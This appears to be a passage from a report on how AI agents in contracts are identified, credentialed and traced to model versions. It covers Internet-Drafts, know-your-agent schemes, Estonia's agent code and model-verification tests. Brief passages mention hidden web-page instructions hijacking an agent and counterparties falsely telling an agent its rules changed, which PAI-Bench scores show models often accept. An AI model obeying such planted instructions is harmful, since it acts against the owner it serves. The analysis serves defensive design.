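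Chan and colleagues' approach, which gives each model a new number linked to the old one, can hold the same information as a lasting name with successor records. If someone forgets to add a link, the supplier will not recognize a known customer and will probably ask questions. The supplier will probably not ask if a successor record is missing, because the new software looks like the old software. The lasting name suits a contract better, since the supplier mainly cares who pays, but it needs a stricter duty to report changes.

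The wholesaler may not want to publish its instructions, since a supplier that knew the agent's limit was €0.50 would ask for €0.50. The record can instead contain a digest of the instructions, which shows that they have changed but not how. However, a supplier that could guess the rest of the wording could find the limit by computing the digest for each of the 61 whole-cent prices from €0.40 to €1.00 and checking which one matched. The wholesaler can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before computing the digest.

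### When the provider keeps the weights

So far the record has contained a digest of the weights wherever one was needed, but most deployers cannot produce one. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights private, so the wholesaler sees only text. It cannot reconstruct the weights from any amount of text exactly enough to compute their digest.

The provider could publish the digest, which would help the wholesaler notice an announced update, but the wholesaler still couldn't check that the weights with that digest were used to answer its request on 1 December. A provider may also run rounded and unrounded copies of a model under one name, so there could be several correct digests. For a closed model, the successor record usually contains the provider's name for the model and the date, and it is only as reliable as the provider's statement. A provider could improve on this by signing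 a statement of the version with every answer. The supplier would still have to trust the provider, but it would not have to take the wholesaler's word for the version.

If the wholesaler runs an open model on its own servers, it can compute the digest itself. The supplier then has to trust the wholesaler's word that those weights produced the message. How a firm might prove this later is a separate problem.

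A deployer that can't inspect a model's weights can still test its behavior. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, proposes asking an agent a fixed set of questions, reducing its answers to a short code and comparing that code with an earlier one. If the codes differ in more than a set number of places, the software reports that the agent has drifted. This could catch the kind of silent change that appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash during repeated shopping trials.

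The method needs a function that gives similar codes for similar answers, because with an ordinary hash such as SHA-256, a single different word would change about half of the code. It also needs a threshold that allows for a language model's normal randomness. Even then, a match shows only that the agent answered these questions much as before, so a new model could pass and still be more willing to pay €0.55 for a box.

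### Two Internet-Drafts on agent identity

Several engineers have tried to turn lasting names into technical standards. Two have published their designs as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months at most unless its author replaces it. Both are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted, so neither binds anyone.

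*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) describes identifiers for a proposed protocol that agents would use to exchange requests. When an agent starts work, the platform that oversees it signs a document called the Agent Genesis, which records the agent's origin and owner. The agent's identifier is the SHA-256 digest of that document, not of the model's weights, so it stays the same throughout the agent's life even if the model changes.

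Every request must also include an identifier for the owner, the person or organisation accountable for the agent. If the owner sells the agent, the platform must issue a new Agent Genesis, and the agent gets a new identifier. This fits contract law quite well. If the wholesaler sold its purchasing agent to a rival, the rival's orders would carry a different identifier, and the supplier would be less likely to bill the wrong firm.

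After each interaction, the responding agent produces a signed record of what happened. Each record includes the digest of the agent's previous one, so the records form a chain. The fields Hood lists cover the agent, the owner, the request, the action and any decision that authorised it, but none identifies the model. The records of 1 March and 1 December would show the same agent and the same owner, and the supplier could not tell from them that the weights had changed. Others can register further fields, so a later text could add one for the model.

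The chain also makes it awkward to run several copies under one identifier. Each record must contain the digest of the previous one, so hundreds of copies working at once would have to take turns or share a single record-keeper. If two copies each continued from the same record, the chain would split, and the draft treats a broken chain as a sign of forgery or omission.

A companion draft, *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), describes a public log of an agent's lifecycle events. The platform signs the entries, so an agent cannot rewrite its own history. The log must accept an entry when the platform issues or revokes an agent's identity, suspends or reinstates the agent, or marks it as deprecated. A change of model isn't on this list, although platforms may register other kinds of event. The draft also provides for optional certificates, which it recommends renewing every 90 days.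 A 24-month contract would outlast eight consecutive certificates while the agent's identifier stayed the same, which is a good reason not to use the certificate as the agent's name.

Hood evidently sees a need to record new models. *The Industry's Mess with IAM for Agents* (Hood, 2026), published 11 days after the identifier draft, describes a "Genesis Lineage" that records each time someone retrains the agent's underlying model or the agent changes owner, which would be very close to a successor record. The identifier draft contains no such lineage, so a developer who followed it exactly would build a system with a lasting name and no history of models.

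*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a registry modeled on the domain name system, which assigns names to websites. Competing companies would register agents under common rules, and each agent would get a permanent number that nobody could reassign. Where possible, the registry would tie the number to a security chip with a key that nobody can copy. Each chip could support only one identity within each part of the registry, so a fraudster who wanted 1,000 identities there would need 1,000 chips. Agents without a chip could register at a lower level of trust.

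The chip identifies a machine, not a model. In the box example, the chip would be in the wholesaler's computer or a rented server, while a closed model would run on the provider's servers. The provider could therefore replace the model's weights without affecting the chip. This is by design, as Drake says the identity should persist across software updates and hardware repairs.

Drake keeps changeable facts out of the name because including them would "either freeze a mutable property or require identity reassignment". He puts them in separate signed statements attached to the identity. His list of attributes has no field for the model, but it allows any verified statement, so a provider or tester could use one to name the current version. An identity can also link to a successor, but only when the agent is transferred to another registration company or another part of the registry, not when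 its model changes.

A supplier would worry that an agent's record makes a human operator's email address optional, whereas Hood requires an owner. Another worry is that a reputation, good or bad, stays attached to an agent's identity permanently. This is reasonable for unpaid bills, but careful bargaining by the March model is a poor guide to how the December model will bargain. Drake wants independent services to calculate reputations, but they would need the missing model history to do it properly.

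Version 03 of Drake's draft expired on 24 November 2026, and version 02 of Hood's identifier draft expired on 3 December. Either author can file a new version at any time, so a firm should look up the current text before building on either design.

### The model as a replaceable part

Hood and Drake give an agent a lasting name but don't say what has to stay the same for the name to remain accurate. Zhao and Zhao's (2026) answer, which they call RIPA, in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, defines the lasting agent as its identity, memory and "body". Identity is a file with the agent's name, relationships and values. Memory includes its notes and unfinished tasks. The body is the versioned software around the model, including the code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the program that runs it and the computer can be replaced.

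On this view, the wholesaler's agent in December is the same agent as in March. The retirement in June and the fine-tuning in September both changed the replaceable part. The new price limit in October changed the body, which produced a new version of the same agent. If the wholesaler had thrown away the memory and written a new identity file, it would have created a new agent, even with the same weights.

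The copy made in November is a harder case. Both copies have the same identity, memory and body, so comparing their files cannot show which one is the continuation. RIPA therefore requires a record of which copy has authority to act. To move an agent to a new model, its keepers first stop the old version and raise an authority number, so that the system rejects anything the old version still attempts. They then save and check the agent's state, connect the new model, load the saved state, and check the agent again before it resumes work. In June, such a procedure would have prevented the retired model's late reply from accepting a price after the successor had taken over.

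Zhao and Zhao tried this on an agent already in use. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced both its model, going from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the program that ran the model. Finally, they moved it from one chat service to another. None of these changes altered the digests of its identity and memory, the version of its body, or the identifiers of 22 earlier tasks.

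In a second study, the researchers set up new agents and moved each one from OpenAI's Codex to another AI system, Muse, and back. Each agent added up three numbers before the first move, multiplied the total after it, and recalled the result after moving back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. In another test, they killed the program handling a request before it could answer. The task resumed from its saved state, and the system rejected a reply labelled with the old request's number.

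These results show that the records survived in a small number of simple tasks, with a person relaying messages to Muse. Zhao and Zhao state that the results do not show that the agent behaved the same way afterwards. They also could not confirm which closed models had served them, because their logs contain the model names they requested without independent confirmation from the providers. They did not know which model Muse was using. The authority number stops only copies that obey the system, so a thief who copied the wholesaler's agent and a working key could keep signing orders until someone cancelled the key.

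### Whether the new model keeps to the identity

Zhao and Zhao also built a test called PAI-Bench, described in *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), to measure how faithfully a model follows an assigned identity. They wrote 16 fictional identities, each with a name, a "parent" identity that came before it, a mission, values and rules about who may change it. They gave each identity to three OpenAI models and asked 32 questions in separate conversations, which produced 1,536 answers. Some questions asked for facts, while others asked the agent to apply its values to a decision or were designed to trick it into accepting a false identity. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The overall score excluded safety and arithmetic questions.

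Half of the identities were wholly invented, and the other half mixed themes from the lives of dead public figures. The table gives percentage scores for the two halves in that order.

| Score | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 75.2 / 72.7 | 66.0 / 66.5 | 85.2 / 81.6 |
| Recalling facts about the identity | 75.9 / 79.9 | 71.4 / 77.7 | 77.7 / 79.0 |
| Resisting false claims about it | 57.0 / 53.1 | 55.5 / 60.2 | 65.6 / 70.3 |
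| Accepting authorised changes and refusing others | 85.2 / 67.2 | 61.7 / 51.6 | 89.1 / 73.4 |

With the same identity files and surrounding software, Sol scored 15 to 19 points higher overall than Terra. A deployer that changed only the model could therefore see its agent follow the same files noticeably better or worse. The low scores for resisting false claims matter in bargaining because a counterparty might falsely tell the agent that its owner had changed its rules. This is another reason to keep the price limit in the payment system.

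The exact scores may be unreliable because each model answered each question only once per identity, and the researchers chose Astra as the main judge after seeing some of its grades. When Claude Opus 5 graded the answers for the first half of the identities, its average was 12.5 points lower.

One finding comes only from searching the answers for particular names, so it doesn't depend on a judge. When the models were asked directly for the agent's parent identity, the answers named it in all 48 combinations of model and identity. When they were asked to describe themselves and their origins in four sentences, only one of the 48 descriptions named it, while 14 included the agent's own name and 39 the name of the underlying software. In a follow-up with eight identities and one model, asking explicitly for each item raised the number of descriptions with all three key names from none to seven.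 A supplier that wants to know which agent it is dealing with should read the name from a signed record rather than rely on the agent's description of itself.

PAI-Bench compared fresh installations and did not move any agent from one model to another, so its results only suggest what might happen after a change of model.

Neither work establishes a legal identity. Zhao and Zhao use "identity" to describe how a system functions and don't claim that an agent is a person, and PAI-Bench does not test whether an agent belongs to the firm it names. Continuity under RIPA can also differ from continuity in law. If the wholesaler sold its agent to a rival with the identity, memory and body intact, it could count as the same agent under RIPA, but the rival would be bound by its next order. If the wholesaler deleted everything and installed a new agent with an empty memory, it would count as a different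 agent under RIPA, but the wholesaler would still owe for the boxes.

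## How do know-your-agent schemes name a responsible person?

Know-your-agent schemes check which AI agent is acting, who answers for it and what that person has allowed it to do. In most of them, a person or firm issues a credential, a signed statement that names the agent and sets out its powers. The box supplier could use one to learn that the account buying 10,000 boxes a month belongs to a real wholesaler, and that the wholesaler lets its agent agree prices. The supplier would learn very little about the model, because the credential concerns the owner and the agent's key. An agent can therefore generally get new weights in June and keep using its credential from March.

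### A phrase borrowed from banking

To prevent money laundering, regulators have long required banks to identify their customers. The name "know your agent", or KYA, copies these "know your customer" rules. John Thornhill, in The Straits Times' *‘Know Your Agent’ will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026), expects every individual and business to need something similar for software. A month earlier, the president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments group Ant, told a conference in Macau that KYA would be the next compliance challenge for financial firms (Gordon, *‘Know your agent’*, 2026).

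The comparison with banking is fairly loose. Banks have a legal duty to check their customers, while know-your-agent is so far mostly a collection of products, trials and proposals that firms are free to ignore. A bank's customer also remains the same person after the check, whereas an agent's software can change while its owner stays the same.

The phrase "know your agent" also covers very different things. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, added a module to its "Know-Your-Agent framework" in October, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Sumsub KYA Update soll KI-Agenten kontrollierbarer machen* (2026). Daly (2026), in *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, uses the phrase for payment controls that Visa, J.P. Morgan's Kinexys and the invoicing companies BILL and Billtrust are testing. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, describes work by the foundation behind a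 global company identifier, an alliance that writes login standards, and a company that checks faces. Some of these schemes identify a firm, while others ask a person to approve what the agent is about to do.

Tom Loosemore, a consultant who advises public services, gives the most useful definition of know-your-agent. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes it as two habits rather than a product. First, when software arrives with evidence of who runs it and what its owner allowed, the organisation checks that evidence and keeps a record. Second, before anything important happens, the organisation limits the action itself, for example by capping spending or asking the owner again. The second habit is needed because many agents work through a person's ordinary browser, where a website may see only a logged-in customer.

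### One delegation, from first check to cancellation

One of the more developed schemes is the Know Your Agent Operating System, or KYA-OS, which is a specification for identity and delegation, not an operating system. The identity company Vouched wrote it as an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, and gave it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, in March 2026. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* explains that the specification was renamed to reflect its use with other protocols too. A task force at the foundation is still developing it, and adoption is voluntary.

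Keisner and Hobbs describe the scheme for Vouched in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*. It involves a user who delegates, an agent, a service the agent tries to use, and a verifier, a program that checks the agent's credentials before the service accepts its request. In the box case, these would be the wholesaler, its purchasing agent, the supplier's sales system and a program in front of that system.

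First, someone the supplier trusts, such as a bank or an identity company, confirms that the wholesaler exists and that the manager setting up the agent can act for it. Keisner and Hobbs write mainly about consumers, for whom the check only has to identify one person. For a firm, the check must also link the manager to the company, because a credential signed by a junior clerk might not prove that the clerk can act for the firm.

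The agent then gets a decentralized identifier, a name that leads to a public key without relying on one central register. The agent's software holds the matching private key. On 1 March, the wholesaler signs a delegation credential. Suppose the credential names the wholesaler and the agent, lets the agent buy cardboard boxes and agree prices of up to €0.50, forbids it to change bank details, and runs until the end of the year.

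When the agent accepts a price, it presents proof of its own identity, proof of the wholesaler's identity, and the delegation. It should also sign the message with its private key, because otherwise anyone who had copied the credential could use it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency, warns about this weakness in the simple access keys that many firms give their agents, which are often stored unprotected in files and logs.

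The supplier's verifier checks that nobody has altered the credential, that the wholesaler signed it, and that the message came from the agent named in the credential. It then compares the action with the permission. The price of €0.40 on 1 March is within the limit, but the price of €0.55 on 1 December exceeds it, so the verifier should refuse the December price even though every signature is genuine.

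Keisner and Hobbs compare the delegation to a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to sign for another. A company handling a house sale may never have met the seller's attorney, but it can read the document to see what the attorney may do. The comparison fits the scope of an agent's authority better than it fits the agent's judgment. A seller normally chooses an attorney she trusts, and that attorney is still the same person when the house is sold, whereas an AI agent's model may change after the delegation.

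A credential gives the agent no power to make new deals once it expires or the wholesaler cancels it. KYA-OS has three levels of conformity and supports cancellation only from the second level up, so a supplier should know which level it is dealing with. The supplier also has to check for cancellations. If its verifier downloads the list of cancelled credentials once a day, a thief with the agent's key could place orders for almost a day after the wholesaler cancels the credential.

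The contract stays in force even if the credential expires or is cancelled. If the wholesaler let the credential lapse in August, it would still have to take 10,000 boxes a month, and an employee would have to send the orders.

A research proposal from January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* by Tobin South and colleagues, builds a similar chain from OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and limits what the agent may do. Many services already support the underlying standards, which is a practical advantage. In both this proposal and KYA-OS, the agent has its own identifier, but the chain leads back to whoever delegated to it as the responsible person.

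### When the supplier can read the limit

A visible limit strengthens the wholesaler's legal position. A hidden €0.50 maximum probably wouldn't bind the supplier, just as the hidden condition in *Kidd* didn't bind the singers. But if the supplier's verifier has read that maximum, the supplier can hardly claim it believed the agent had authority to pay €0.55. The wholesaler would then have a good argument that the price stayed at €0.40, and a better one if the contract made the credential part of the agreed procedure for attributing messages.

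However, a supplier that can read the limit will tend to ask for that price. Paying €0.50 instead of €0.40 would cost the wholesaler €1,000 a month, or €15,000 over the remaining 15 months. That is less than the €22,500 it loses at €0.55, but still a lot to pay for a safeguard.

The wholesaler could ask an outside verifier to read the credential and tell the supplier only whether a proposed price is allowed. The supplier might still find the limit by proposing one price after another, so the verifier would have to restrict the number of attempts. Or the credential could leave out the price and let the agent change the contract price by up to 10 per cent without a manager's signature. If the contract sets the same limit, the supplier already knows it.

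### What the payment networks sign

Card companies have a narrower aim than KYA-OS. They want shops to accept agents' payments and banks to be able to resolve disputes afterwards. Visa, Mastercard and Google all launched designs for this in 2025, and each covers a different part of the purchase.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop uses a published key to check that they come from an agent Visa recognises. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token that a registered agent can use within the permission the cardholder gave. Google's Agent Payments Protocol relies on signed "mandates". If the customer is present, she approves a specific basket and price. Otherwise, she signs her instructions and limits beforehand.

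These differences affect what the supplier can prove if a deal goes wrong. If the box agent had paid through a system that signed only the agent's requests, the supplier could prove which agent had visited but not that the wholesaler had agreed to €0.55. An advance mandate would show the wholesaler's limit, and an approved basket would show its consent to the exact price. But a firm loses much of the benefit of an agent if a manager approves every basket.

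A payment record does not determine which contract terms apply or who decides a dispute about them. Two agents may exchange signed prices without exchanging anything about late delivery or where to bring a claim. In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings as an alternative to court, addressed this with its Legal Context Protocol, which carries terms and a forum for disputes. The protocol complements a know-your-agent check but cannot replace it, because a supplier still needs to know whom to bring a claim against. The choice of forum is an agreement between the two firms, so a new model on one side should not affect it.

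### Official registers and a standards project

Estonia has gone furthest towards an official scheme. When the government announced its plan in June, it said the aim was to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity, according to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026). In *Built for Delegation*, Ilves (2026) gives his personal view that the plan extends Estonia's existing system of delegated authority to software and does not make agents legal persons, although some headlines suggested that they would get legal rights.

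The draft links an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, where authorities can look up whom an agent is acting for. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government first planned to include companies and allow several agents per person, but then limited the first stage to individuals with one agent each. The wholesaler could not register its purchasing agent under the narrower plan.

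Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and advised ministries not to approve the draft as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, objected that a code alone makes nothing secure. He said an agent would also need a way to prove its identity and sign documents, about as strong as the national ID card. Liina Vahtras, the responsible minister, replied that the codes were meant to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. That is a reasonable argument for labelling agents, but it does not answer Ansper's objection about security.

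The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November. The Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости reports in *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) that the bill is meant to make an agent's actions safe, controllable and traceable to a particular person. Teige writes in *Estonia's Code for AI* that the bill would let people register a code but would not require them to.

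US Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in June that would set up a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The draft, which is not law, would also make agents operate like fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people they serve first. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the federal government had no unified system for identifying its own agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

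The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing voluntary guidance through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the idea in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invited comments until 2 April. They asked what information an agent's identity needs to include, whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task, how to issue and cancel keys, and how to tie an agent's acts to a human's authorisation. They proposed to build examples from existing standards such as OAuth.

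The February paper received more than 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST used them in its August blog post, which it followed in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the page uses where the February paper had "AI".) The demonstration was still only planned, according to the notice for a talk on 10 November.

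Its first phase will cover only agents inside a single organisation, where someone controls both the agents and the systems they use. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work, so the first phase will not help the box supplier when it receives an order from a stranger's agent.

The August post reports NIST's finding that people commonly give agents their own passwords, which makes the agent's acts look like the person's. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. If the wholesaler's agent logged in as the purchasing manager, the supplier could easily name a responsible person, but neither firm could later tell which prices the manager himself had agreed.

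### A new model with the same credential

The foundation's two accounts of KYA-OS don't mention a change of model. They describe an identifier that belongs to the agent and a delegation that covers a task, so nothing in June or September would invalidate the credential. The verifier would see the same agent with the same permission from the same wholesaler.

The NIST concept paper comes somewhat closer. It asks whether permissions could adjust when an agent's circumstances change, such as when it gains access to new tools, but it doesn't ask about replacing the model. A reader's comment under the NIST post describes the wider difficulty well: "The agent changes tools mid-run. The key is still the same."

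| Scheme | Status | What it ties down | Effect of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| KYA-OS | Voluntary specification, still in development | The user, the agent and the permission | Not mentioned in the foundation's accounts; the credential would still check |
| Visa's protocol | Commercial | The agent's requests | Signatures from the same key would still check |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Commercial | The payment token and the agent allowed to use it | The token does not depend on the weights |
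| Google's protocol | Commercial | The customer's instructions or approved basket | The mandate does not depend on the weights |
| Legal Context Protocol | Voluntary | Terms and a forum for disputes | The agreed terms should still apply |
| Estonia's agent code | Bill approved by the cabinet | The person behind the agent | The link to the person would stay the same |
| NIST project | Guidance in preparation | Nothing yet | Not among the questions in the concept paper |

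A payment network could require agents to register again after every update as a condition of membership, but no one could tell from the signature alone whether an agent had done so.

This is acceptable for deciding whom to bill, since the wholesaler owes the money whichever model its agent uses, but less so for deciding whether to rely on a new price. KYA-OS also includes reputation among the things a service may want to know. If reputation is tied to the identifier, a new model inherits its predecessor's record, as in Drake's registry.

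Short-lived credentials would help somewhat. Suppose the wholesaler's delegation lasted 90 days and the wholesaler renewed it on 30 May, 28 August and 26 November. A model that took over on 15 June would then work for at most 74 days before someone had to sign again. Someone would also have to sign for the fine-tuned version from September on 26 November, five days before it accepted €0.55. But this works only if a person tests the agent at each renewal. Software can renew a credential automatically, and a busy firm will probably allow that.

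A better solution is to write the contract's testing clause into the credential, so that the agent may order boxes with any model but revise prices only with a version the wholesaler has tested and listed. The supplier would then need a reliable way to tell which version is running.

### Privacy and the cost of getting in

Naming a responsible person also creates a record of what that person does. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares a traveller who visits several airline websites with one who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview her employer doesn't know about. The second traveller has revealed far more. Services that can recognise the same agent, or trace different agents to the same person, can combine such details.

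Flanagan argues that a service often needs to know only that an agent has authority, not who gave it. A cinema selling a ticket can check that the payment is good and ignore the buyer's name. I doubt this is enough for a long contract, because a supplier that has promised boxes for 24 months needs to know whom to sue if the payments stop. But the supplier could let an intermediary hold the name and release it only in a dispute.

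Firms have privacy interests too. If the wholesaler's agent used the same identifier with every box maker, the box makers could share what they knew about its orders and prices. A separate identifier for each supplier would make this harder, and each supplier could still get proof that the wholesaler was responsible for the agent it was dealing with.

Estonia has chosen to start with a voluntary naming code for individuals, even though companies sign larger contracts and have less privacy to protect.

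These schemes also disadvantage people who can't easily prove who they are. Birch (2026), in *The Know-Your-Business Business*, argues that checking agents requires checking businesses first, and that there is no standard way to do this. The closest thing to a worldwide business number is the legal entity identifier, which regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Just over three million are in use, while one commercial database tracks more than 625 million businesses. A supplier that insisted on this identifier would turn away more than 99 per cent of those businesses, including most small firms. It would also turn away someone who runs an open model at home with no company behind the agent.

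The first level of KYA-OS is meant to ease this by accepting logins that services already use. Anyone can also create a cryptographic key for free, but a key doesn't identify anyone unless someone has checked who holds it, so an unchecked key lacks the identification the supplier most wants. For small purchases, the supplier can ask for payment in advance instead. For a large contract on credit, the supplier would need that identification, but it would also have asked an unknown human buyer for references.

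Strict checks may also reward agents that don't identify themselves. Loosemore's diagram for declared agents includes the rule "No signature, no entry". An unsigned agent that announces itself is refused under that rule, while one that clicks through its owner's browser may get in as an ordinary customer. That is a good argument for his second habit, because a spending cap limits both agents in the same way.

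### Checking the owner and not the conduct

A supplier might read too much into a successful check. The wholesaler can be a respectable firm with a valid credential and still run an agent that orders ten times too many boxes. An attacker might also trick a properly registered agent with a hidden instruction on a web page, and the agent's signatures would still be genuine.

Keisner and Hobbs accept that services still need their own monitoring and defences. SpruceID, another identity company, recommended in its comments to NIST that firms continuously watch what agents do. It also recommended that an agent needing wider powers send a request that a human approver or another authorised agent can understand without further context. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests will click "allow" without reading, and the record will then show a human approval that means very little. In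 the box case, it would be sensible to ask the manager about a price rise of 37.5 per cent but not about routine orders.

Checking the owner's name gives the supplier someone to bill, warn and, if necessary, sue, since it can't sue a model. The name is not evidence of how the agent will behave.

Many of the people promoting these checks also sell them. Vouched wrote KYA-OS, employs a "Head of Know Your Agent", and describes its framework as "the universal solution". Birch quotes a Juniper Research estimate that financial firms spent about $20 billion on checking customers and businesses in 2025 and may spend more than $30 billion in 2030. He believes most of that money goes on repeatedly collecting the same evidence from the same registers. Checks on agents could easily repeat that pattern, with a new fee for each agent or each update.

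Vouched's best reply is that it gave the specification away. Other companies can now build on it, and the foundation's members can change it. An open format lets a firm reuse an identity check, though the check itself still costs money. If the wholesaler's bank has already verified the company, the wholesaler could show the same signed result to every box maker, and any box maker that trusts the bank would have no reason to pay for another check.

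## How can anyone prove which version signed?

It is fairly easy to prove, without the model's weights, that the wholesaler's agent accepted €0.55 on 1 December. It is harder to prove which model produced the acceptance, because usually only the provider knows. To find out whether the March model would have refused, someone has to run it, and the provider may no longer offer it.

Suppose the wholesaler refuses to pay more than €0.40 and the supplier sues in December 2028. American sales law generally gives a party four years to sue, so a two-year delay is unremarkable, but a model may be retired in that time. By December 2026 Anthropic had retired every Claude model it released in 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024.

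A court might want to know whether the wholesaler's agent sent the acceptance, what instructions and information the agent had, which model ran, and whether that model would do the same again. The supplier's claim for the price depends mainly on who sent the message, since the law attributes the message to the wholesaler whichever model wrote it. The version matters if the contract lets only tested versions agree new prices. Whether the March model would have refused matters mostly when the wholesaler tries to recover its €22,500 from the provider.

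### Logs, signatures and dates

The supplier can prove the acceptance with the message, its signature and the wholesaler's public key, and the check works as well in 2028 as in 2026. The wholesaler might reply that a thief stole its private key in 2027 and backdated the message. A time-stamping service can rule this out. On the day of the deal, the supplier's software sends the service a digest of the signed message. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it, without seeing the message.

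The signature doesn't show why the agent accepted. To show that, the wholesaler needs a log of the full text the model received (the instructions, notes from memory, results from tools and the supplier's offer), along with the model's answer and the model name the provider reported. The wholesaler could edit this log before a trial, but if it sends the supplier a digest of each day's log that evening, a log edited later won't match the digest. The wholesaler could still write a false log on 1 December, but it would have to do so before knowing there would be a dispute.

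Booth and colleagues asked in their February concept paper how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, but didn't propose an answer. Intent is harder to log than actions. An agent can write down a reason for accepting €0.55, but the same model generates that reason, and something else may have caused the decision.

Deployers shouldn't rely on a provider to keep these records. In June 2026 OpenAI announced it would shut down its stored prompts and its testing platform on 30 November. A wholesaler that kept its March instructions only there could have lost them the day before the December deal. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days for safety purposes (*Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*), so its copy of the 1 December exchange could be gone by New Year. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention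 policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers can now keep this material on their own servers instead.

Anthropic lets customers download a file of their usage, broken down by access key and model, and this file is worth saving. If the purchasing agent has its own access key, the file links that agent to a model name, and it comes from the provider rather than the wholesaler.

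### Signed model files and attested chips

The developer of an open model can sign a digest of the weights file. Anyone who downloads the file can then check that it came from the developer and that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't show that the wholesaler's agent was using that file on 1 December, because the wholesaler could have had several models on its server.

Hardware attestation is meant to fill this gap. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer. When the server starts, the processor computes digests of the software it loads, and that software computes a digest of the weights. The processor signs a report of these digests, along with a random number from whoever asked for the report, so that nobody can reuse an old one. To connect the report to the acceptance, the software also creates a signing key inside the protected part of the processor and signs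 each of the model's answers with it. In 2028 the supplier could check the answer's signature, the report and the manufacturer's certificate in turn.

With a closed model, the provider has to run this system and publish the digest of each version. Even then, the report covers only what the protected software measured. If the agent's memory and tools were on another machine, someone could have changed them without affecting the report. People with physical access to a server have also extracted secrets from processors of this kind, so a court would have to consider who had access to the machine.

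### Testing a service from outside

An outsider can test, without the provider's help, whether a service is running the model it names. In 2024 Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed sending the same prompts to a service and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing the responses. They flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recount in *AgentProv*.

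Many services add hidden instructions to their customers' requests, and these can cause a mismatch even when the weights are the same. Wang and colleagues kept the weights of five models fixed and changed only these instructions. The 2024 test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 trials, and for three of the models a single blank space was enough to cause this error.

Their own method looks at which tools the model chooses rather than the text it writes. They give a model a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do it equally well. Models have fairly stable preferences among such tools. They run 20 tasks 50 times each and measure how far the pattern of choices differs from the trusted copy's. They then shuffle the two sets of results 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. The method told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and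 never flagged a model compared with itself. In the trials with hidden instructions, it gave one false alarm in 15. A full test costs less than a dollar.

In two trials, the test passed a service that answered half its requests with the genuine model and half with a cheaper one. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. For a closed model, that means the provider's official service, so the test can catch a dishonest reseller but can't show that the provider itself is serving the right weights.

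Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for services that replace only some of their answers. They run the claimed model on their own computer and measure how surprising it finds each answer. The score for an answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where sₜ is the surprise at each piece of text (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it), Hₜ is the average surprise to expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest services use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the researchers first adjust the temperature until the scores centre on zero. They then count the answers that still score above 3. Depending on the model and the length of the answers, they flag a service when more than five to eight of 200 answers do.

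The test raised false alarms at most 6.9 per cent of the time on each of 26 honest services. When a service replaced 10 per cent of its answers, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the case closest to an ordinary update. With short answers from one supplier of the old release, it caught 33 per cent of these substitutions. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it caught at most 7 per cent, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. A complete switch to a new version should be easier to detect, but the experiments didn't include one. The test also requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models.

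Neither test could settle the box dispute in 2028, because both need many answers from a service that is still running, and the agent accepted €0.55 in one message. Mei and colleagues point out that partial substitution cannot be detected from any single response. A test is therefore useful evidence only if someone ran it around 1 December.

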